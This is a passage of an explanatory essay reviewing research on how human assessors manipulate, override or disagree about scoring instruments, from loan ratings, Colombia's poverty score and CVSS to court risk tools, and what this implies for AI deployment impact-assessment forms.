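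Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) surveyed 109 evaluators about how they report and interpret Static-99R scores. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises their answers. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence tended to favour comparing the person with ordinary offenders, reporting reoffending rates over five years, and including statements of uncertainty. Those who usually worked for the prosecution favoured comparisons with high-risk offenders and rates over ten years, both of which make the same score sound worse. State-agency evaluators tended to fall between the two groups, but closer to the prosecution.

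Nobody assigned these evaluators to a side, so lawyers may have hired people whose habits suited them. The survey also records what evaluators say they do, not what they did in particular cases. Even so, it shows how a form made up largely of checkable facts can leave evaluators room to choose a preferred answer after they calculate the score. Canada's form removes that room because the score alone determines the level. An AI team makes a similar choice earlier, when it decides whether to compare a system's error rate with that of its best officers, its average officers or an old computer program.

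A German experiment also found a bias in the evidence that participants cited. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each received an invitation from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. They rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence that had persuaded them.

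Whether participants were hired by the defence or the victim's side made no statistically significant difference to their credibility ratings. But those hired by the defence listed more evidence against the allegation. Otzipka and Volbert scored the lists from −1 (all the evidence favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the victim), and the two sides differed by 0.19. A reviewer who looked only at the ratings could have concluded that the experts were impartial.

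Half the participants had also filled in a grid that made them mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with three explanations. The grid did not measurably reduce the lean. The two sides' evidence scores were 0.23 apart with the grid and 0.14 apart without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment had 159 participants instead of the planned 206, so it could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the grid or a modest bias in the ratings. Earlier results are also mixed. Otzipka and Volbert note that one research team produced allegiance with letters from opposing sides, while another did not with the same letters. Allegiance evidently does not always occur, and a few lines from an imaginary client may be too weak to produce it reliably.

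### How a score affects the person who reads it

Receiving a score may also change how a person decides. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Some made decisions about criminal defendants awaiting trial, and others about applicants for government home-improvement loans. Both kinds of decision involve more than risk, because detention deprives a defendant of liberty and the loans exist to help people whom banks turn away.

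Within each setting, Green and Chen showed a computer-generated risk score to some participants and not to others. They also asked some participants to estimate the risk that each person posed, and others to decide whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Asking the same participants to do both would have drawn their attention to risk and spoiled the test, so the researchers used the estimators' average as a stand-in for how risky the deciders thought each person was.

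The loan results show why Green and Chen needed both groups. Seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Lower estimates should have reduced rejections, but the rejection rate stayed at about 22 to 23% because participants who saw the score also became more cautious. At an estimated risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate fell to 14.9% when the score changed only estimates of risk, but was 23.2% when it also made participants more cautious.

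In the pretrial setting, the score made people react more strongly to differences in risk. They became less likely to detain a defendant they saw as a 30% risk and more likely to detain one they saw as a 60% risk. The simulations suggest this shift widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice these effects, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

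Nobody in this experiment supplied the inputs or stood to gain from a low score, so it is not direct evidence about gaming. It concerns how people use their discretion when a score is only advice. Professionals may respond differently from paid online volunteers, and judges often override such scores in practice. Still, the finding is relevant to a senior official who must approve a system after its score has set the safeguards. If "Level II" makes her think mainly about the hazards on the form, the score may influence how she weighs everything else, including benefits to the public that don't affect the score.

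### Security experts disagree about software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is closer to an AI deployment form than the courtroom instruments are. Companies use it to rate software flaws and decide which to repair first. An assessor answers eight items about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

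In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate common types of flaw. Each person rated four, using the same short descriptions as everyone else in their group. The researchers focused on three items: whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network ("attack vector"), whether the attack needs some action by a victim ("user interaction"), and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component ("scope").

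| Item | Flaw | How participants answered |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF in Google Chrome | Network about 70%, local about 30% |
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Local about 60%, network about 40% |
| User interaction | Web attack that runs when a victim clicks a crafted link | Required 76% |
| User interaction | Web attack that runs when anyone visits an infected page | Required 58% |
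| Scope | Each of five flaws | Unchanged about 60%, changed about 40% |

Changing one answer can change a flaw's severity rating. The official score for the Chrome flaw is 8.8, which is high. By the CVSS formula, an assessor who differs from the official answers only on scope gets 9.6, which is critical, and one who differs only on the attack vector gets 7.8. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses".

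Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate on these items, but those who consulted the official documents during assessments did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. The guidance on attack vectors is also scattered across several of them, so much of the disagreement probably comes from unclear items and unread instructions.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 stayed at the same severity, 24 went down and 27 went up. Honest error should produce a roughly even split like this. The participants had no apparent motive to change their answers but often did, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of gaming.

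Wunder and colleagues chose items that experts had already called troublesome, so their figures overstate how much people disagree on CVSS as a whole. The participants also had less information about each flaw than they would have at work. Nobody gained or lost by the ratings, so the study measures inconsistency but not how much a stake in the outcome would bias the scores.

It did record one clear case of an assessor working backwards from the score. While rating a weakness he considered minor, a participant admitted to "arbitrarily selecting" the answer that an attacker would need physical access, to force a low score. He had nothing obvious to gain and may well have been right that the weakness was minor, but he was still gaming the score. A reader of the finished form would have seen only the false answer about physical access, not his reason for giving it.

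### Do raters agree about AI?

Some tests of AI forms have found much better agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System to rate threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments for shoppers. Eight independent raters scored a selection of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the reference rating. But each band covers a range of scores, so two raters could answer several items differently and still land in the same band.

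In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their ratings were identical for 60% of the controls and within one level of each other for 96.7%. They disagreed mainly where the evidence for a control was a written description rather than something they could inspect.

The paper argues that one-level differences are unlikely to dominate the results, because each has only a local effect. That is reasonable for an overall picture of a system's defences, but less reassuring near a cut-off, where an assessor may need to move only one item by one level to cross it.

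In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), agreement between raters also depended on the type of question. Four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act into categories. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about requirements that needed expert judgement about which risks are specific to AI. Because they classified passages of law rather than scored AI systems, this is only indirect evidence about deployment forms.

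For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored how published reports on AI models had evaluated the models' effects on society. Two volunteers independently scored each of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85.4% of them. The volunteers worked from finished documents and had no stake in whether a model scored well.

None of these studies gave raters a reason to prefer a particular answer, so their agreement figures are of limited use to an agency judging its own forms. Pacific Standard reports that in research settings, two experts who score the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Yet a short talk with a lawyer was enough to create an average gap of three points. Inter-rater agreement is still worth measuring, because a motivated assessor can easily justify a preferred answer to an item that neutral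 raters cannot answer consistently. But high agreement among neutral raters does not show that the department that wants the system will give the same answers.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied a setting closer to that of a real deployment form. They divided 38 university students into small teams and gave each team an impact assessment from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The teams had one class session to assess an imaginary video chatbot, either a general-purpose one or one that interviewed job applicants.

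The forms influenced what students worried about. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product, and their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Five students, all of whom had used Microsoft's form, added stereotyping to their main concerns. Some who had used the American form became concerned about children, whom only that form mentioned. The numbers are small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, but the results suggest that a form can prompt people to notice a hazard and that a hazard missing from the form may get less attention.

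Each team included a student who played a product manager responsible for commercial success and another who represented users. Johnson and Heidari compared opinions before and after the exercise, but did not test whether these roles led to different answers. Researchers could test the effect of allegiance directly by giving all assessors the same file on an AI system, randomly telling half that they work for the team launching it and half that they work for its reviewer, and comparing the answers item by item. A third group assigned to neither side would show which side's answers had shifted.

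## Lending and welfare records of inputs changed near a cut-off

Bank loan officers do not need to be assigned to a side, because they earn more if a loan goes through. An officer enters facts about a customer, and a computer turns them into a rating. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses records from a large European bank that refused every application with too poor a rating and, like Canada's form, allowed no overrides.

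### A bank without overrides

Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 of the bank's loan officers handled 242,011 applications for consumer loans. The rating ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and combined five scores. Four of them drew on an outside credit agency, personal details such as age and sex, the customer's account, and any earlier loans. The fifth, the financial score, depended on the income, costs, assets and liabilities that the officer entered. The computer rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off. The officer could not overrule a rejection but could change an entry and request a new rating. Officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application and a maximum of 69.

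The bonus could be as much as 25% of an officer's fixed salary. It depended on the volume and terms of new loans, not on whether customers repaid them. Managers ranked the officers at least once a week. An officer earned slightly more for a customer with a better rating, but getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much as improving the customer's rating by one notch.

On 4 May 2009, when only ratings of 11 or better passed, an officer entered an application for a loan of €4,000.

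| Attempt | Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 2 | 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 3 | 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
| 4 | 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 5 | 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan accepted |

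Adding €50 to the income did not change the result, but the application passed when the officer cut the debts by more than half, to €10,000. The officer then withdrew it and tried debts of €19,000, which failed. Less than a minute later, the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. Someone fixing a typing error would have no reason to go from €10,000 to €19,000 and back, and Berg and colleagues conclude that the final figure was clearly not a correction.

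The bank's official systems kept only the fifth attempt, so anyone who opened the file saw a customer with €10,000 of debt and a passing rating. One risk-management system stored every attempt, but loan officers generally didn't know about it and risk managers had rarely used it. After the bank granted loans, risk managers compared a random sample of files with documents such as salary certificates. An inflated salary would contradict the certificate, but the file may contain no document showing a debt that the officer left out.

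### Attempts rise on the wrong side of the cut-off

On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy. An application rated 12 would have passed in December but failed in January. The rating system and the officers' targets stayed the same, although fewer customers could now pass.

Berg and colleagues used this change to compare applications from before and after January that had the same first rating, and to compare applications just above and just below the cut-off within each period. The second method is a regression discontinuity design, which assumes that cases on either side of a cut-off are much alike except for the rule that applies to them.

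| First rating | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Under the old rule, the number of attempts jumped between ratings of 14 and 15. Under the new rule, most of that jump disappeared and another appeared between 11 and 12. Attempts hardly rose for good ratings, which suggests that officers had not simply become more careful during the financial crisis. After Berg and colleagues controlled for differences between customers, loans and officers, a first rating that failed the cut-off was associated with about 30% more attempts.

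The ratings of applications that failed at first improved by about 0.6 notches on average between the first attempt and the last. Nearly all of the improvement came from the financial score, the part that officers could most easily alter. About 5,600 of the roughly 35,400 applications that failed at first (16%) had a passing rating by the last attempt. Applications that passed at first improved by only 0.02 notches, even though a better rating would have raised the officer's fee a little. This fits the formal models' prediction that people are much less tempted to alter inputs when the reward rises gradually with the score than when it jumps at a cut-off.

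### Honest corrections and false ones

A rejection is a good reason to check for mistakes, so extra attempts don't prove that anyone cheated. Berg and colleagues therefore looked at how often the loans defaulted. If officers were fixing honest errors, loans that took many attempts should default no more often than loans with the same final rating that took one or two.

Customers whose loan officer had made more than two attempts defaulted more often, but only right at the cut-off. While the cut-off was 14, customers with exactly that rating defaulted within a year 7.1% of the time if the officer had made one or two attempts, and 12.2% of the time if the officer had made more. After the cut-off moved to 11 in January 2009, the figures for customers with a rating of 11 were 7.8% and 10.1%. For ratings two notches better than the cut-off, the difference was about half a percentage point before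 the change and close to zero afterwards.

Across all loans, the default rate was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher when the number of attempts was one standard deviation higher (2.63 instead of 1). The average default rate was 2.49%, so this is a relative increase of 12 to 16%, although Berg and colleagues give it as 10 to 15% in their introduction. Defaults were also more common when attempts followed one another quickly, and when the officer had lowered the customer's recorded costs or liabilities. The first rating helped to predict default, but the change between the first rating and the last did not, as one would expect if the new entries contained no new information about the customer.

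These results rule out that officers were mostly making even-handed corrections, but they are weaker evidence about intent. An officer might search a rejected application for mistakes, enter only true corrections, and stop as soon as it passed. The customer's rating would still be too good, because the officer never looked for mistakes that had helped the customer. This would be motivated judgement rather than gaming, though it could raise default rates in much the same way. Sequences like the one in May 2009 are harder to explain innocently.

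In the journal version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) reach the same conclusion and add that manipulation was widespread among loan officers. Low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. The incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Officials can also retry answers on Canada's online form without leaving a public record. They earn no commission and have to publish their final answers, so they may have less reason than the loan officers to manipulate an answer and more to fear if they do. But researchers would lack the evidence that exposed the loan officers. Berg and colleagues needed the stored attempts to see the changes and the defaults to judge them. An agency could start storing attempts right away, but to find an equivalent of a default, it would have to follow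 systems after deployment and record the harm they do.

### When a second officer must approve

The bank let officers grant loans without anyone checking each entry first. One remedy is to have a colleague without a sales target approve every rating. Brown and colleagues studied this arrangement in 10,568 ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks. All six banks used the same form, which combined a score from the firm's accounts with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as the quality of its management. Officers answered each question on a scale from below average to above average. The result was a rating from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely). Officers could also override the rating in either direction by filing a written reason.

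About 77% of the ratings then went to a credit officer, who could correct them and made the final decision. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings would need this approval, because it depended on their rank and the amount the bank stood to lose. To measure how far a loan officer had shifted a rating, Brown and colleagues compared it with the rating the firm would have received if the officer had answered "average" to all seven questions and had not overridden the result.

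Loan officers pushed ratings up by 0.2 notches more when a credit officer had to approve them, equivalent to raising about one client in five by an extra full notch. For firms with strong accounts, where the seven questions had the most influence, almost all of this increase came through the answers rather than through overrides.

The credit officers' behaviour helps explain why. They reversed roughly one in six overrides but hardly ever corrected a rating over the seven answers, perhaps because an override comes with a report, while an answer such as "above average" for management is hard to dispute. New and experienced loan officers inflated ratings by about the same amount, but the new ones relied more on overrides and the experienced ones more on the answers.

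A credit officer's correction also had no detectable effect on how the corrected loan officer rated the next client. Like the senders in Kartik's model, loan officers seem to have expected corrections to remove some of what they added.

Brown and colleagues could not assign the reviews at random. Ratings that needed approval involved larger firms, and most of the six banks reviewed nearly all of their ratings or nearly none. At the one bank with plenty of both, the estimated inflation was 0.16 notches, but it fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the officer's experience and sex. The contrast between open overrides and quietly adjusted answers is probably more reliable than the size of the inflation.

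At the two banks that also supplied default records, clients whose ratings loan officers had raised were less likely to default than other clients with similar accounts. Among weaker firms whose ratings needed no approval, a one-notch increase was associated with a default rate about four percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.5%. Increases predicted default about as well when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers' own corrections had no measurable relation to default, so their review did not measurably improve the accuracy of the ratings.

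Loan officers therefore used the same seven answers both to favour their clients and to record information missing from the accounts. A bank that deleted the questions to stop the inflation would also have lost this information. Impact ratings on an AI form have the same problem, since the team that built a system has the most reason to play down its dangers and often knows the most about them.

A second review can still work in some settings. Brown and colleagues cite Tobias Berg's work on mortgages, in which risk managers did reduce credit risk. They note that officers who lend to small businesses have more discretion and may know more that never reaches the file. A reviewer of an AI deployment is probably closer to the small-business case if she sees only the completed form and the documents that the project team chose to attach.

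### How a bunching test works

Few organisations keep a log of every attempt. Researchers usually have only the final scores and have to look for bunching.

Suppose there are 20 systems at each true score from 41 to 60, and scores of 50 or less pass. Half of the assessors, like the one in the earlier worked model, report any score up to 6.67 points above the cut-off as exactly 50. The other half report the true score. The record then contains 10 systems at each score from 51 to 56, and 80 systems at 50.

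To measure the bunching, a researcher sets aside the scores near the cut-off, fits a smooth curve to the rest and extends it across the gap. In this example, the curve predicts 20 systems at every score. The record has 60 more than predicted at 50 and a total of 60 fewer at scores from 51 to 56. Because the surplus matches the shortage, it looks as though cases have moved from those scores down to 50. The economist Justin McCrary developed another version, in which the researcher fits a separate curve on each side of the cut-off and tests whether the two meet there.

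Both versions assume that the scores would form a smooth curve if nobody had a reason to change them. This needs checking, because a sharp drop between neighbouring scores can occur without manipulation. In officers' first entries at the European bank, 37% fewer applications had a rating of 12 than a rating of 11 even when both ratings passed. After January 2009, when a 12 failed and an 11 passed, the drop was 42%. Berg and colleagues ran McCrary's test on the first entries and found no bunching. Officers had no reason to distort a first entry, since a rejected attempt had almost no consequences for them and they believed that nobody would keep it.

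Even when bunching is clear, researchers can identify its cause only with evidence beyond the final scores, such as a change in the rule, a second source of data on the same population, or a record of what happened later.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia's government began to interview households in poorer neighbourhoods and give each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, a score of 47 or less qualified people for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

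The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the score, but municipal officials organised the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to these officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. According to the weights that Camacho and Conover reproduce, a family received 7.3 points if its main earner had finished secondary school and 1.6 if the earner had not finished primary school. Changing this answer from the first to the second would lower a family's score from 52 to just over 46.

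The bunching appeared almost as soon as the officials had the formula. Camacho and Conover estimated how far the curve of scores dropped at 47 in each year. From 1994 to 1997 their estimates were between 0.02 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate jumped to 0.87 in 1998 and reached a peak of 1.68 in 2001.

They tested several innocent explanations:

- The formula might produce more scores just below 47 by chance. They worked through its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
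- The recession of 1999 might have made more families poor. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, and the curve was smooth each time.
- Municipalities might have become better at finding poor families. The number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady apart from peaks around elections, and better targeting would have shifted the whole curve instead of creating a sharp drop at one score.

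Much of the motive seems to have been electoral. In the early years many people believed an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most clearly in 1997. Once people understood that they needed a low score, politicians had more to gain from changing it. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or stand for another office later.

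Camacho and Conover compared municipalities by how close the previous mayoral race had been. In the six months before the next election, the jump at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger where that race had been one standard deviation closer. They found no such relation in the preceding six months, or at the same time a year earlier. This comparison rests on only 132 observations, so it is much less certain than the bunching itself. The jump was also slightly smaller where more people read the main national newspaper or where there were more community organisations, both of which might make cheating riskier.

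The false information was mostly in the recorded answers, and officials rarely typed a false total over the true one. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, the parts for housing and utilities matched in more than 99% of households, and the recalculated scores showed the same drop at 47 as the official ones. An auditor who checked only that the software had added up the points correctly would have approved nearly every file.

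Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of some 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified. They hesitate to call all the changes harmful, since the formula may have misjudged some people who were in real need. But if officials chose whom to help by political connections, the money went to supporters instead of poorer families.

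When the government began a second round of interviews in 2003, it used a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found households manipulated the second version too. Even so, Colombia's experience is the strongest evidence here that giving assessors the weights is risky.

### False answers far from the cut-off

A bunching test can detect only distortion that clusters near the cut-off. If every assessor in the worked example understated the true score by five points, the whole curve would shift five points to the left and remain smooth. Systems with true scores from 51 to 55 would all pass, and the test would detect nothing. It would also miss an assessor who reports 44 because they expect auditors to look for scores of exactly 50.

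In Colombia, some officials recorded scores far below the cut-off without any apparent need. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet their forms listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Officials had apparently found a set of answers that qualified and reused it, so these people's scores did not add to the excess at 47.

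To look for falsified records, Camacho and Conover calculated, for each municipality and month, the share of families whose scores on all four parts of the form exactly matched another family's, and flagged cases where this share was unusually high. The flagged records covered about 415,000 people, 97% of whom had scores below 47, compared with only about half of respondents in the 1993 household survey. This method would miss an official who varied the false answers slightly.

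Repeated answers may be more practical to look for on AI forms than bunching near a cut-off, because bunching tests need many cases. Suppose a government has published 40 assessments, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 169 points. On average, about one will fall within the four points just below any given cut-off. Finding three there would be weak evidence of gaming, because chance alone would put three or more there about 7% of the time, and would do so at one or more of Canada's three level boundaries about 19% of the time. A reviewer needs far fewer forms to notice that a department has given the same written reasons for "little to no impact" on two unrelated projects, though a department that runs several similar systems may have good reason to repeat its answers.

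## Records of overrides and of discretion that moves elsewhere

In Colombia and at the European bank, people who wanted a particular score could enter the answers that produced it. Other instruments rely mostly on court files or government databases, so their inputs are harder to alter, but officials are free to override the result. American courts and agencies have used such instruments for decades, and their records show how often officials override a score, in which direction, and sometimes whether they were right.

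### Probation officers who raise the level

US federal probation officers, who supervise people after prison or instead of it, score each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. It has 15 items and gives a total from 0 to 18. A total of 5 or less means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. People at higher levels get closer supervision. Officers can override the level if a supervisor approves. Policy allows overrides for a few categories of people, including those with convictions for sex offences. For anyone else, the officer has to write a full justification.

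In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues examined the first assessments of 259,571 people between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode 27,480 of these assessments, or 10.6%, and about 99% of the overrides raised the person's risk level. When officers overrode a low-risk assessment, they moved the person directly to the highest level nearly half the time.

| Risk level | Rearrest rate within two years, by original level | Rearrest rate within two years, by level after override |
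|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (only 33 people) | 16.9% |

The table covers only people whose levels officers overrode. The original levels distinguished fairly well between people who were later rearrested and people who were not, but the levels that officers chose did not. Cohen and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is roughly the chance that someone who is later rearrested had a higher level than someone who is not, with ties counting as half. The overrides lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

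Most of the loss of predictive accuracy came from the policy on sex offences. Officers moved 93% of the people in that group to the highest level, so the levels barely distinguished between them, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Discretionary overrides in individual cases reduced it less, from 0.67 to 0.63. More than half of the reasons probation officers gave for these overrides concerned things the instrument had already counted, such as drug problems. The Swiss loan officers who raised their clients' ratings, by contrast, were partly recording useful information.

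Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests and so made the officers look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels, but both sets cover the same people, so the rate could not have differed. An earlier study they cite, of 58,524 assessments, is more helpful. It found that people with overrides were rearrested at about the same rate as others with the same original level. Either the officers had not spotted any extra danger, or the extra supervision happened to cancel it out. The figures also count all new arrests alike, so they can't show whether officers were right to worry about rare but very serious crimes.

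Despite these results, Cohen and colleagues would not ban overrides. They warn that officers who lost the power to override might manipulate the scores instead. They did not test this, but the loan officers at the European bank, who could not override scores, did change the inputs.

### Judges who set the score aside

Judges usually have more freedom than probation officers. In 2011 Kentucky made a risk assessment compulsory in pretrial release decisions. The law's default for defendants with low or moderate scores was immediate release without secured bail (money put up before release), but judges kept the final decision.

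Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge followed the default for only 37% of these defendants, releasing them without secured bail. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never did. When judges overruled it, many defendants could still get out of jail by paying bail.

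Virginia's courts use a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders who could receive a lighter sentence, either probation or a shorter jail term. The median judge gave a lighter sentence to about 40% of the offenders recommended for one, and the share ranged from about 20% among the strictest judges to almost 70% among the most lenient. After courts statewide adopted the score, the overall rate of lighter sentences barely changed, from 34% to 33%.

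Virginia's judges did use the score, despite what these figures suggest. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for a lighter sentence were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, and the two effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

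One reason is that the judges had a different goal. The instrument treats youth as a strong sign of risk, while courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate from simulations that full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. These overrides would count as mistakes if judged only by how well they predicted crime, but many judges would defend them. The same discretion also let judges treat people unequally. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the racial gap in sentences widened, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same score.

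A high override rate can also hide a large effect of recommendations on cases where the judge is undecided. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes what seemed to set the better judges apart. They were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had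 aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave. The sample had only 62 judges, so these differences are suggestive at best.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it.

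### Call workers and a faulty score

A scoring error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what officials do when a score is wrong. The county's child-welfare hotline decides which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, its call workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from government records. The workers don't enter the data, so they can't change the inputs to get the score they want. If the model scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, it flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

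For some time, faulty database queries gave the model zeros where a family had a history. Most of the scores workers saw were still close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated in that range, the county later provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Children whose correct score called for a flag were about equally likely to get an investigation whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

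The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's copy was not. Many had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these advantages mattered most, or whether newer staff would do as well.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the model had flagged by mistake, so they resisted the false flags somewhat. However, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later paper with the same main title, found signs that false flags still led to unnecessary investigations, though there were only 41 such cases, too few to be sure. The errors were also not random. Families with long histories had more data for the fault to erase, so cases with scores that were too low may have been riskier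 to begin with. That weakens any precise estimate of the workers' skill, but they clearly did not simply follow the score.

The workers' discretion also reduced the racial gap that the model alone would have produced. If the county had investigated the same number of cases but chosen those with the highest scores, it would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the others. With the workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%, about the same gap as before the county introduced the score.

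People do not always correct errors in the cautious direction. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway and others of Maryland courts, where human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but they gave more lenient sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low. Giving a person the final decision therefore does not guarantee that anyone will notice a wrong input. A senior official who approves an AI system may lack the independent view of the facts that the Allegheny workers had.

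### Sentencing guidelines and the choices of prosecutors

In 1987 the US government introduced sentencing guidelines that limited federal judges much more than an advisory score does. The seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history determined a range of months on a grid, and judges normally had to choose a sentence within that range. The aim was to make sentences depend less on which judge a defendant got.

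The sentencing guidelines somewhat reduced the differences between judges. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges with similar caseloads. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, before the guidelines, and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, between 1988 and 1993.

Critics replied that the discretion had moved to prosecutors, who choose the charges and supply much of the evidence that determines where a case falls on the grid. Comparing judges can't test this claim, because if two prosecutors treat the same conduct differently, two judges may both apply the guidelines perfectly and still give very different sentences.

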